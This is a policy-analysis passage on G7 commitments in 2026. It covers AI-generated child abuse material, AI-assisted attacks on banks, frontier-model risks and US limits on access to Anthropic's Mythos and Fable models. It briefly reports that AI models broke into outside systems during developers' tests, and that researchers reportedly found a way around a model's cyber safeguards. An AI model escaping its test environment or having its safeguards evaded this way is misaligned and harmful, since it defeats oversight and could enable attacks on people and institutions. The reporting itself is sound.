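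The ministers' statement that abuse material is illegal across the G7 is therefore true of recordings of real children, but only partly true of wholly synthetic images, which AI makes easy to produce.

Britain has gone furthest in banning the tools used to make this material. In February 2025 the government announced plans to make it a crime to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply an image generator designed to produce child sexual abuse images. The bill was in its late stages in March 2026. By October the government said it had banned such models, according to InternetUA. A ban on the tools matters more than a ban on images alone, because police who find a LoRA (a small file that adapts an image generator) on a suspect's computer no longer need to show what the suspect made with it.

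The European Commission has proposed a similar offence, which would also cover fine-tuning a model for the purpose. Governments and the European Parliament were still negotiating it in March 2026, when the Internet Watch Foundation published *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026). In the United States, senators reintroduced the STOP CSAM Act in May 2025. It would make online services liable for hosting or promoting abuse material, with fines of up to $1 million per incident, or $5 million if a child comes to harm. The bill would not create an offence for the generators themselves.

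A tester who gets an AI model to produce a child sexual abuse image has made an illegal image. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* describes this as an obstacle to checking AI products in Britain. In November 2025, the British government proposed a legal defence for such testing by AI developers and designated bodies, including the foundation.

Without such a defence, developers have to work indirectly. They can test whether a model will produce adult pornography and whether it will draw children, then infer whether it could combine the two. They can also clean their training data and filter the output. These precautions are sensible, but they don't rule out that a determined user could get abuse material from the finished model. The G7 leaders call the prohibition non-negotiable in the development of AI systems but don't say how a developer may lawfully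 check that its system complies. A shared rule on testing would take little effort and would probably help more than another declaration.

**Removal.** The United States has the clearest deadline, though its law on synthetic images is in some respects the most permissive of the four. Under the Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, platforms must remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. Companies had until May 2026 to set up the procedure. The act covers AI fakes and protects both children and adults, but the image must show a recognisable person, so nobody can use the act to request the removal of an image of an invented child.

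The UK's Online Safety Act, as parliament passed it in 2023, requires services to take down illegal content "swiftly" once they know about it, and the EU's Digital Services Act uses "expeditiously". These words can be stricter than the American deadline of 48 hours, since a regulator might expect a large platform to act within minutes, but they can also allow more delay, because the platform can argue about what was reasonable. A victim can understand a fixed deadline and complain when it passes. The leaders could have given "effective" removal a definite meaning by adopting the American deadline.

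### What has happened since June

The ministers have met at least once since the leaders asked them to assess progress by the end of 2026. At their online meeting on 20 October, France proposed an international platform for scientific cooperation on the risks that young people face online, and the participants planned further talks on launching it, according to 春夏冬. The chair's statement covers only frontier models, so the ministers left no joint public record of what had improved in children's safety since May.

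By early December, the ministers had not published an assessment of progress, and the platform had not launched. The leaders' deadline was still a few weeks away. The leaders did not ask for the assessment to be public, so the ministers could meet the request by discussing progress among themselves. France gives up the presidency at the end of December. If the platform has no budget, staff or host by then, its future will depend on whether the United States wants to continue a French project.

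There are small signs that national governments are using the principles. In June, Japan's communications ministry gave its working group on protecting young people a summary of them (総務省, *Ｇ７デジタル・技術大臣会合について*, 2026). This shows that officials have the text in hand when they discuss domestic rules, which is roughly the purpose of such principles, but it doesn't show that any rule changed.

The strongest national measures also came before the 2026 texts, so the G7 can't take credit for them. The European Commission made its proposal in 2024, Britain announced its ban on image generators in February 2025, and the Take It Down Act became law that May. The G7 texts might still help spread these measures, and the fairest test is whether a member that is behind on one of the points in the table catches up in 2027 or 2028.

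### Are the promises too vague?

Child-safety groups welcomed the May principles but wanted more. In *G7 Principles Mark Step Forward for Children's Safety Online*, a statement for the charity World Vision, Harvey (2026) praised the emphasis on building safety into products from the start, but called implementation "the real test" and asked for enforceable rules. The Internet Watch Foundation, also a charity, makes more specific demands in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*: a legal requirement that AI products be safe by design, a ban on "nudify" apps (which turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude), and the closing of legal gaps between AI-generated and other material. The G7 texts contain none of these in binding form and do not mention nudify apps.

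Taylor criticizes the G7 more harshly, for continuing to rely on voluntary principles and for putting too much of the burden on children and parents. The claim about the burden slightly understates Principle 3 and the leaders' demand for detection, but it describes the balance of the documents well. Educating a fourteen-year-old can't stop a classmate from making a fake nude from her school photo.

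Taylor's main example is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which she says produced 23,000 items of abuse material in 11 days. The number matches an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which extrapolated from a sample of Grok's images. The group counted sexualised images that appeared to show children, not all of which would meet the legal definition of abuse material. Even if far fewer did, the episode shows how much one large, badly protected service can produce in days. By comparison, the foundation's analysts found 8,029 items across the internet in a year.

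Critics complain that the G7's promises are voluntary and vague. Warren points out that the G7 is not a forum for making binding rules, which answers the first complaint but not the second, since a voluntary text can still be precise. The leaders could have promised to make image generators built for child abuse illegal by a certain date, or to create a legal defence for testers, and left each parliament to do it. Neither promise would have been any more enforceable than the present one, but anyone could have seen whether a government kept it.

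### Do scanning and age checks go too far?

Privacy advocates worry that governments will act on the language about "effective detection". Whether such detection threatens privacy depends on what a company scans and how.

The older method compares each image with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. It makes few mistakes, but it only finds images that somebody has already identified, so it misses newly generated ones. To catch those, a company needs a classifier, which is a program that estimates whether a new image shows abuse. Classifiers make more errors than fingerprint matching does.

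Even a classifier with a low error rate will wrongly flag many images if it scans enough of them. As a hypothetical example, suppose that a messaging service carries 100 million images a day, that 1,000 of them show abuse, and that its classifier catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging one innocent image in a thousand. Each day it would flag about 900 abusive images and 100,000 innocent ones, including family photos from the beach. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged images would show abuse. This is why many people who support fingerprint matching oppose classifiers in private messages.

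End-to-end encryption adds a second difficulty because it prevents the service from reading messages, so the service can scan them only on the user's phone before they are sent. Supporters of this scanning argue that checking for known images there leaves the encryption intact. Opponents reply that a government could later order the service to use the same software to look for other things, such as political material. The leaders ask for detection and privacy in the same document without saying which should take priority.

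The EU's position on detecting child sexual abuse material is unsettled. A temporary exemption from its privacy rules, which had let messaging services scan voluntarily for such material, expired in April 2026. Two months later, the EU's representatives at Évian joined the other leaders in stating that providers must detect it. The Internet Watch Foundation has campaigned for lawmakers to restore the detection rules, and in October it used its new figures to press for action in *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found*.

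Screening AI image generators is less intrusive than scanning private messages. A company that runs a generator on its own servers can check requests and results before it delivers anything, as OpenAI already does, without examining anyone's private correspondence. Mistakes also do less harm, since the user loses a picture and doesn't face a police report unless a person has reviewed the case. Neither method would stop offenders from making images with adapted models at home, though scanning messages could catch some of them when they share the images.

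Age checks raise different objections. To keep children out, a service has to check adults too, which can require them to hand over an identity document or a face scan. A company that stores these can leak them. Some adults will avoid lawful material because they don't want a record of viewing it. Strict limits can also cut children off from support, and Warren notes that social media can help queer and other marginalised young people find company.

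On paper, the ministers took these objections seriously. Under Principle 1, age checks should use the least invasive means and protect privacy, and the G7 ministers describe free expression and privacy as a core part of protecting minors. Supporters can also point to systems in which a third party tells the website only that a user is over 18, not who the user is. How well this works depends on the third party's honesty and what records it keeps, and the G7 has set no standard for either.

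Members disagree on how far to go. Britain consulted in spring 2026 on bans and curfews for under-16s. After a legal ruling overturned France's age limit on social media, President Emmanuel Macron asked for an EU-wide ban for under-15s, according to FW.MEDIA's *Mineurs et réseaux sociaux* (2026).

Age checks are a weak tool against abuse material in particular. They may keep some teenagers away from nudify apps and some children away from sexual chatbots, but they don't stop an adult from making abuse material with a downloaded model.

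Finally, some civil libertarians object to the ban itself, asking whom the law protects if nobody real appears in an image and nobody shares it. The Internet Watch Foundation replies that offenders often train or adapt models on photographs of real abuse, which victimises survivors again, and that the material encourages sexual interest in children. It also describes AI images so realistic that its experts sometimes recognise them as fake only because they know the child and know that the scene never happened. The argument about survivors is strong wherever real images went into the model. The claim about encouragement is harder to prove. Realism may be the most persuasive argument for a government, because police who can't tell an invented child from a real one may spend weeks searching for a victim who doesn't exist, which delays help for children in danger.

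## What have they promised about AI-assisted cyberattacks?

In their texts on AI-assisted cyberattacks, governments mainly give tasks to their own officials, whereas in those on child abuse material they mainly make demands of companies. G7 leaders have asked their officials to share more information and keep discussing the risk. Finance ministries have also agreed to rehearse for an attack, according to Japan's finance minister.

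### How AI changes the contest

AI makes it faster and cheaper to find flaws in software, both for attackers who want to exploit them and for defenders who want to fix them first. The G7 Cyber Expert Group (2025), which advises finance ministers and central bank governors, said in a September statement on the financial sector that AI can help defenders notice unusual activity and decide which repairs to make first. It can also help criminals find weaknesses and write convincing fraudulent messages. Outsiders may also manipulate a bank's own AI tools or extract private data from them.

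After a bank finds a flaw, someone has to write a patch (a repair to the software), and engineers have to test it and install it without interrupting payments. Suppose a bank can safely install 50 patches a week and a new model finds 1,000 flaws in its systems. Fixing them all takes 20 weeks, and an attacker with a similar model needs only one that the bank hasn't fixed yet. The order of repairs therefore matters a great deal. If only 40 of the flaws would let someone stop payments or empty accounts, the bank can fix those in the first week.

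Defenders also have an advantage, because a software company can use a model to check its own code for flaws before releasing it. Better models could eventually leave attackers fewer flaws to find. Older software that banks already use is the harder problem.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that attackers have the advantage, but it doesn't prove that AI was decisive. *AI-attacker mot banker ökar* (Colliander, 2026) cites International Monetary Fund findings that in more than 70% of cases that year, software suppliers had barely had time to fix a flaw before somebody exploited it, up 20 percentage points from 2025. That figure measures how fast attackers moved, whatever tools they used. The article also describes attacks on large South Korean banks that exposed the personal data of at least 140,000 people. The hackers reportedly used advanced AI tools, but the article doesn't establish what they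 could have done without them.

### Why Mythos alarmed finance ministries

Mythos, an AI model from the American company Anthropic, is unusually good at finding software flaws. Defenders can use it to repair their systems, but cybersecurity experts feared it could also speed up attacks, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. G7 finance ministers and central bank governors discussed the model at a closed lunch in Paris on 18 May 2026.

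Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said afterwards that American firms had reached a fundamentally different level of capability and could detect vulnerabilities "with a probability exceeding 70 percent" (Financial Services Agency, *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki*, 2026). She did not explain which vulnerabilities she meant or how anyone had tested this, so the figure is better evidence of the ministers' alarm than of what Mythos can do.

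Finance ministries had particular reasons to worry because banks buy software and computing services from many of the same suppliers, so one flaw can expose dozens of banks at once. Banks also depend on confidence, and customers who can't reach their money may rush to withdraw it when the system comes back. Andrew Bailey chairs the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 group of large economies created after the 2008 crisis to watch for risks that could spread across borders. In August, Bailey (2026) warned governments about frontier AI in *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*. He called its cyber risk the "most immediate concern" and urged companies to prepare for disruption at several firms at the same time, according to Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*. By then, AI models had also broken into outside systems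 during their developers' tests.

Access to Mythos was a separate worry, because a bank that can't use the best model may learn about its weaknesses from an attacker who can. At the May meeting, Katayama argued for access among like-minded countries and reported that no member was particularly negative about the idea after hearing the American explanation. Weeks later, President Donald Trump told Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its advanced models. Katayama also expected competition from China. In July she raised the possibility that attackers would exploit future Chinese models, according to Jiji Press' *Japan's Katayama Says G7 to Discuss AI Defense Standards* (2026).

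Security agencies were more concerned about the volume of patches. Martin reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had warned of greater risks for organisations that can't keep up with faster patching. In July the European Systemic Risk Board, which oversees the EU's financial system, issued a formal warning that advanced models could make attacks faster, larger and more sophisticated.

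### The G7's four channels

The table lists the four G7 channels for the security of frontier models, based on 春夏冬's account of the October 2026 chair's statement.

| Group | Who sits in it | Track in 2026 | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital and Technology Working Group | Digital ministries' officials | Digital | AI policy, including the Hiroshima process |
| Cybersecurity Working Group | Heads of national cybersecurity agencies, or officials in similar roles | Runs alongside the ministers' tracks | Threats and technical guidance |
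| Cyber Expert Group | Cyber specialists from finance ministries, central banks and financial supervisors | Finance | Attacks on the financial system |
| Ise-Shima Cyber Group | Foreign ministries' officials | Foreign affairs | Attacks by states, and rules for how states behave online |

The Cybersecurity Working Group is the newest. Italy proposed it during its 2024 presidency, and it first met in Rome that May, according to *The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group* by ANSSI, the French national cybersecurity agency. ANSSI ran the group in 2026. The Ise-Shima group is named after the place in Japan where G7 leaders agreed to create it in 2016.

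### How an attack on banks would pass through them

Suppose criminals use an AI model to find a flaw in payment software that banks in four G7 countries buy from the same supplier, and payments begin to fail.

1. **The banks tell their supervisors**, who can compare notes through the Cyber Expert Group and agree on what to tell the public.
2. **National cybersecurity agencies examine the flaw** and press the supplier for a patch. They know their counterparts from the Cybersecurity Working Group.
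3. **Foreign ministries take over part of the case** if the evidence points to a government. They decide whether to accuse it publicly, and the Ise-Shima group is where they can coordinate.
4. **Somebody has to contact the AI developer** to close the attackers' accounts or preserve records. Digital ministries know the developers best, but police or a cybersecurity agency would probably have to make the request.

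Officials have rehearsed the first step most thoroughly. On 18 May 2026, the Cyber Expert Group completed an exercise that simulated a large attack across all G7 jurisdictions. Finance ministries, central banks, bank supervisors and market authorities took part (Bank of Canada, 2026). The exercise followed one in 2024, and the group has since adopted a long-term plan to hold them more often. The organisers did not describe the scenario as involving AI.

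The threat is most likely to be missed in the gaps between groups' responsibilities. The supplier in this example is not a bank, so a financial supervisor may have little power over it. Agencies may want to keep the flaw secret until a patch exists, while supervisors want to warn every bank immediately. The AI developer might notice the suspicious activity before any payment failed, but a warning sent to a digital ministry would reach people who understand AI policy and may not know which banks use the software.

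No G7 group is responsible for settling such conflicts. At their October meeting, digital ministers discussed a high-level group that could link the tracks but did not set one up. Governments can partly solve the problem at home by putting their own central bank, cybersecurity agency and digital ministry in regular contact. They also have channels outside the G7. Katayama said the Five Eyes had come up in the May talks, though Japan is not a member.

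### What the leaders asked for in June

The leaders gave AI and finance one paragraph in the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), issued at Évian on 17 June. It contains three requests:

- Finance ministers and central bank governors should "further discuss" the opportunities and potential risks of AI, including in finance, with supervisors, global financial institutions and technology companies. They should consider productivity and jobs as well.
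- The Cyber Expert Group should, "as appropriate, enhance information sharing and identify best practices" in light of recent frontier models.
- Cybersecurity agencies and relevant institutions in existing G7 groups should have more dialogue, which the leaders only "encourage".

These instructions to named groups are better than a general statement of concern, but the groups could not fail to carry them out. One more meeting would count as further discussion, and the Cyber Expert Group can decide what sharing is appropriate. The leaders set no deadline and asked for no report, unlike in their request on children's safety the same day. They also did not mention attacks on banks or name any model.

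Most of the paragraph was not new. A month earlier, the finance ministers and governors had stated in a G7 (2026) communiqué that the Cyber Expert Group was already making efforts, "where appropriate, to enhance information sharing and identify best practices". The leaders asked the group for the same work in almost the same words. They left out another task in the communiqué, mapping the cybersecurity risks and opportunities of AI, although the group could continue with it. The ministers had also welcomed talks on AI between officials and global financial institutions. The leaders added technology companies to those talks, which makes sense because the companies know what their next models can do. The other main addition, encouraging dialogue between agencies and other G7 groups, only weakly addresses the gaps between channels.

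The result fell short of what Japan had expected. In May, Katayama wanted the G7 to agree by the Évian summit on how to respond jointly to attacks, and predicted discussions would become "considerably more concrete" by then. Experts and finance ministry deputies were to spend a month working on measures, but the leaders published none.

### What the groups have done since

The finance track has done the most. In July, Katayama said G7 members would discuss criteria for which flaws banks should fix first, such as those that could lead to deposit outflows or money laundering. This is the right problem to work on, as the hypothetical bank with 1,000 flaws shows. Shared priorities would help most when banks in several countries depend on the same software.

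The ministers and governors met again in Bangkok on 16 October, around the IMF's annual meeting. Katayama announced that they had approved tabletop exercises on AI-driven attacks, in which officials talk through an invented crisis and decide what each would do, without touching real systems. According to Colliander, a Japanese finance ministry official said that the results would help members test existing procedures and revise their crisis manuals, and that private financial institutions might join, depending on the scenario. InternetUA's *Країни G7 проведуть спільні навчання для захисту фінансової системи від кібератак* (2026) reported that, as of 17 October, the organisers had not published dates, durations or a list of scenarios.

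The French presidency described the meeting more cautiously, writing in its communiqué that ministers had "discussed" the effect of frontier models on cyber risk and ways to strengthen collective preparedness. The Italian news agency Radiocor, in its report *G7*, treated this as only partial confirmation of press reports about the exercises. The same difference had appeared in May, when Katayama told reporters that members would "promptly share" countermeasures, while in the written communiqué they promised to share information "where appropriate". Japan may have been more enthusiastic than some of its partners, or the others may have agreed but preferred not to put it in writing. The exercises are probably real, since the minister and an official both described them, but no joint text commits all seven members to holding them.

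G7 foreign ministers discussed cyberattacks in Paris on 9 November, shortly after the FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. They stressed the need for coordinated responses to North Korean attacks, according to *G7 Foreign Chiefs Vow to Cooperate over N. Korea's Cyberattacks* (2026). The report of their meeting does not mention AI. Diplomats may be right to focus on the attacker rather than the tools, because sanctions and public accusations work the same way whether or not the attacker used AI.

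The Cybersecurity Working Group planned a second meeting for the autumn to finish its work before the United States takes over the group in 2027.

### Technical guidance from the agencies

Cybersecurity agencies have produced more practical documents than ministers have. The G7 and Five Eyes agencies often work together on them, with other countries joining according to the subject. All of this guidance is voluntary. The main examples, newest first, are:

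- **A list of ingredients for AI systems (May 2026).** A software bill of materials, or SBOM, records the components inside a program. When somebody discovers a flaw in one component, users can check whether they have it. The Cybersecurity Working Group's *Minimum Elements* applies the idea to AI and covers what buyers and others can reasonably expect such a list to contain. The Italian and German agencies negotiated it, according to ANSSI's *A look back at the plenary meeting of the working group* (2026).
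- **AI in industrial systems (December 2025).** The American and Australian agencies led this guidance on AI in the equipment that runs power stations, factories and water plants. The other Five Eyes countries, Germany and the Netherlands took part. It advises operators to keep people responsible for safety decisions and to have a safe way of working when the AI fails.
- **Protecting data (May 2025).** American, Australian, British and New Zealand agencies advised organisations to record where the data for an AI system came from and to check that nobody has altered them.
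- **Running AI systems securely (April 2024).** Agencies from all Five Eyes countries addressed organisations that run models built by somebody else. They recommended testing a model before use, limiting who can reach it and protecting its weights.
- **Building AI systems securely (November 2023).** Britain and the United States led these guidelines, and agencies from 18 countries endorsed them, including all seven G7 members. They cover design, development, deployment and later maintenance.

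Most of this advice is meant to protect AI systems from attackers, and it does less to protect people and organizations from attackers who use AI. For example, even a perfect list of components would not stop a criminal from using a model to search a hospital's old software for flaws.

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) addressed that danger more directly at its plenary on 27 May 2026. In a declaration carried by an Italian news site, it called for "smart, efficient patching to target the most critical vulnerabilities" and for universal basic security measures. It also argued that governments should expect technology suppliers to secure the products that small businesses use, since those businesses can't do it themselves. This is sound advice, and the emphasis on priorities matches Katayama's. However, the group did not say how quickly a supplier should fix a serious flaw, or what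 should happen if it doesn't.

The Counter Ransomware Initiative, a larger US-led group of governments, has treated AI mainly as a tool for defenders. In 2023 its members announced a project to use AI against ransomware, software that criminals use to lock victims' files and demand payment.

There is some evidence that people use the guidance. The Cyber Expert Group included the 2023 guidelines in the reading list of its September 2025 statement. Britain built on them in its January 2025 code of practice on AI security, which the European standards body ETSI then turned into a technical specification. Companies can write a specification into their contracts, which makes it more useful than general advice. These examples show officials adopting one another's work, but not how many companies follow it.

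The number may be low, because firms that miss legal requirements are unlikely to be thorough about voluntary ones. In May 2026 Sweden's financial supervisor reported that many financial firms did not meet the EU's legal requirements on digital resilience. It had examined 50 banks, insurers, payment firms and trading venues and found shortcomings in areas including their plans for continuity, crises and recovery, Colliander reports. Sweden is not in the G7, but the same EU law applies in France, Germany and Italy.

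### Is this coordination or more talking?

In their June paragraph, the leaders mostly ask for talks to continue. Officials below them have done more substantial work, most clearly in the finance track. An exercise can reveal that a telephone number is out of date or that two central banks plan to issue contradictory statements, and officials can correct such mistakes before an emergency. The organisers of the May exercise said it tested improvements identified in earlier simulations and workshops. If so, the group is learning from its practice.

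The weakness of these efforts is that they are slow. During Canada's presidency, members of the Cybersecurity Working Group endorsed a discussion paper on the AI ingredients list, according to the chairs' record of a May 2025 meeting (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2025). They published the finished document a year later. That is quick for an international text on technical standards, but AI developers released several generations of models in the meantime. The finance ministers took five months to go from discussing Mythos to approving exercises, which then needed scenarios and dates.

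The Cyber Expert Group's 2025 statement is limited in a different way, because it "does not set guidance or regulatory expectations". It offers questions that a bank may want to consider, such as whether its plans for handling an incident cover AI-enhanced attacks. Banks have no obligation to answer these questions, which careful banks will have asked already. The group could have gone further without making law, for example by recommending that supervisors put the questions to every large bank. Sweden's supervisor did something similar in September 2026, when it announced that it would visit financial firms to examine how they protect themselves against advanced AI models.

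Banks also need to prepare for their defences to fail. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in October that banks could no longer assume their defences would hold against AI-driven attacks. The Bank is working with them on plans to rebuild their systems after a severe attack. The G7 exercises would be more useful if they tested this kind of recovery across borders, including the decision about which payments to restart first.

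### The case for working in private

Officials can fairly argue that their communiqués show only a small part of their cooperation. Publishing details of an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. Banks are more willing to admit a weakness to a supervisor if it will stay private, and an agency can share with six partners an early suspicion that it isn't ready to defend in public. The G7 is well suited to these confidential exchanges because it is a small group that meets repeatedly. According to the Financial Services Agency's *Summary of the Joint Press Conference by Minister Katayama* (2026), the ministers agreed in May to strengthen exchanges among their experts specifically because of models such as Mythos.

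The argument is convincing for details of flaws and attacks, but less so for everything else. When journalists asked Katayama what the ministers had decided about advanced AI, she declined to give details because they had met under the Chatham House Rule. That rule allows participants to use what they hear, provided they don't reveal who said it. With so few countries present, describing an argument might reveal who made it, but she could still have described any measures the ministers had agreed on.

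Outsiders can't test the claim that private exchange works. The public would see nothing whether the Cyber Expert Group prevented an attack by warning banks about a flaw or shared no warnings. In its announcement, the Bank of Canada called the May exercise a success but didn't mention any problems, though exercises nearly always reveal some and finding them is the main reason to hold one.

The groups could publish some figures without helping an attacker. After each exercise, they could state how long it took to reach every member's authorities, how many weaknesses they found and how many from the previous exercise were still unfixed. Once a year, they could publish how many warnings they had shared and how long a warning typically took to reach the banks. A poor result might embarrass a government, which is a reason for outsiders to want the figures.

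## What has the G7 agreed about dangerous frontier models and access to them?

In 2026 the G7's digital ministers began to name the worst things an advanced AI model might do. The group's main AI texts from the previous year were about growth. The ministers have agreed to do little about these dangers beyond sharing information. Access to the most capable models became the more contentious issue in June 2026, when the US government moved to block foreigners from using two of them. G7 members have no written agreement on access.

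### From prosperity to loss of control

*AI for Prosperity*, the statement that G7 leaders issued at Kananaskis, Canada, in June 2025 (G7, 2025), is mostly a plan for getting small firms and government offices to use AI. The leaders worried about power grids, jobs in the creative industries and poorer countries falling behind. They did not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. They came closest when they said they wanted AI that "mitigates negative externalities", an economist's term for harms to third parties, which could include anything from a data centre's electricity use to a bioweapon.

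The leaders also wanted AI to be "secure, responsible, and trustworthy". The G7 had used "safe, secure and trustworthy" in the title of a 2024 action plan on AI at work. Ministers kept the newer wording in December 2025 and again in May 2026. The omission of "safe" proves little by itself, but it is consistent with the rest of the 2025 statement.

In their declaration from Montréal that December, the G7 (2025) industry, digital and technology ministers recognised a need for more trust in AI systems and recommended approaches that vary with the sector and the risk, without saying which risks they meant. They also discussed vaccines and other medical defences against future health emergencies, but did not connect these to AI, although the Hiroshima code had listed help with biological weapons as a risk since 2023. Neither 2025 text withdrew the code's list of risks, and both encouraged use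 of the reporting framework built on it.

In Paris in May 2026, the G7 digital ministers were more direct, recognising that malicious people may misuse AI for cyberattacks and to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. They promised a "pro-innovation approach" to these risks and said that governments need to understand advanced AI. Their one new task on the subject was to start discussions with the International Network, the OECD and others on making methods of assessing AI risk easier to compare.

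| Text | Severe risks named | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' statement, June 2025 | None | Wider use of AI by small firms and governments; a work plan on AI and energy |
| Ministerial declaration, December 2025 | None | More trust in AI; guidance for people who read the Hiroshima reports |
| Ministerial declaration, May 2026 | Misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological and radiological capabilities | Talks on comparing risk assessments; more companies in the Hiroshima reporting framework |
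| Chair's statement, October 2026 | The same kinds of misuse, and unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control | A coordinated approach to information on risks and incidents; a high-level group as one option |

These four texts acknowledge the weapons risk but impose no duty to address it. The Hiroshima code calls for developers to look for the risk. But suppose a developer finds during testing that its new model can guide a biology graduate through the steps of making a weapon at which amateurs usually fail. None of the texts calls for the developer to withhold the model or specifies whom to inform, and none commits a government to act.

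The ministers did not explain why they left out nuclear weapons. One possible reason is that a nuclear bomb needs material that states guard closely, so a chatbot's advice would be less useful to someone trying to build one.

The October reference to loss of control is the larger change, because it concerns what a model might do even when no user is malicious. The reference followed a summer in which AI models broke into outside systems while their developers were testing them. However, it appears only in a chair's statement.

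### How Washington cut off access

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched two models, Fable 5 for the general public and Mythos 5 mainly for approved organisations, according to the Danish newspaper B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026). Three days later, the company received a letter from the US government. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the letter as an order to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not block only foreigners at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

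Accounts of the letter differed. Some reports said President Trump personally told Anthropic to block foreigners, and others described a ban. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) noted that the government did not publish the letter. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department.

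The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives the clearest legal account. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had signed an "is-informed" letter, in which the department tells a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The measure was therefore not a presidential order or a published rule. It also wasn't strictly a ban, since Anthropic could have applied for licences. But the letter was binding, and a company that needs a licence for every foreign user has to stop serving them until it gets one.

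The department cited two powers. The first, under a 2018 law, lets it put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Mayer Brown considered the use of both powers novel. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had not treated remote use of cloud software as an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to let the department control such access. The second power is also tied to specific countries, whereas the letter applied equally to users in Ottawa, Tokyo and Beijing. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog adds that the department did not specify which controlled items anyone could make with the models. Mayer Brown accepted, however, that the worry about foreign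 military intelligence had a factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do. An American customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

### Was the danger real?

According to Mayer Brown, the letter followed a warning from an American company that researchers had found a way around the safeguards. The method reportedly gave access to the models' full cyber abilities, including finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) identified the company as Amazon and reported the administration's complaint that Anthropic had not responded seriously.

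Anthropic gave a very different account, saying that the technique it had reviewed found only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without any trick. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards, and none found a method that unlocked a wide range of cyber abilities. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted them to do so through a transparent process set out in law.

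Jeffrey Kessler, the head of export controls, defended the decision when lawmakers questioned him. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global. He said such assessments happen at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body. Without seeing that evaluation, outsiders can't tell which side described the danger more accurately.

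The government's concern extended beyond Anthropic. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. But an older quarrel with Anthropic might also have contributed to the letter. The Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" in March, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026).

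For the other G7 members, why access was withdrawn mattered less than how. British officials had helped test Fable 5 before its launch, but British users lost access along with everyone else three days after launch. Nothing the G7 had agreed required Washington to warn the other members.

### The lunch at Évian

The G7 summit opened three days after the letter. On its last day, 17 June, the leaders had a working lunch with more than a dozen heads of AI companies. Newsday (2026) listed Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Alexandr Wang of Meta, along with the heads of smaller companies from the other G7 members, such as France's Mistral and Japan's Sakana AI. Bitter interpreted the guest list as a sign that no member wants to depend on the United States.

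According to Arab News' *Trump and G7 leaders discuss future of AI on last day* (2026), President Macron, the host, called it "a good thing" that US officials recognised the danger of frontier models, but "a bad thing" that their reaction was in some ways strictly nationalist. He urged Trump not to keep the best AI for Americans and warned that American companies could lose value if their government could simply switch off access. He wanted governments' security agencies to cooperate first.

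Altman asked for an international forum that would set accepted standards for testing, analyse abilities and risks impartially, and give countries a place to cooperate. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, said the group had discussed several proposals. "I think the consensus was we need something," he told reporters. His summary is probably fair, and it shows that the participants were far from a decision.

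The leaders published nothing on access. They looked for common principles but did not agree on a joint declaration, according to DPA's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards* (2026). Macron said that several democratic powers would begin building a platform for common AI standards in the coming months. Bitter also says the leaders agreed unanimously to share data, impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing AI models, but the passage he quotes doesn't mention access or any particular danger. The most visible later reference to the lunch is in the Paris call of November, whose signatories listed it among the groundwork for their text.

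### What happened to the "trusted partners"

The most concrete proposal at Évian was for Washington to exempt a limited number of "trusted partners" from its restrictions. Diplomats told Rose, Rinke and Payne (2026, *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models*) that delegates raised the idea mainly with Lutnick, on the sidelines of the opening dinner. One diplomat said the partners could be countries or companies.

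Whether the trusted partners are countries or companies affects who decides which organisations get access. If Japan were a trusted partner, its government could decide which Japanese banks and agencies used Mythos 5. If the partners were companies, American officials would pick each one, and Japan's government could only lobby for those it preferred.

The US government granted access to individual companies. On 26 June, Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter that dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of named organisations. Foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could also use the model. Anthropic described the approved group as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, Axios reported, and the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place.

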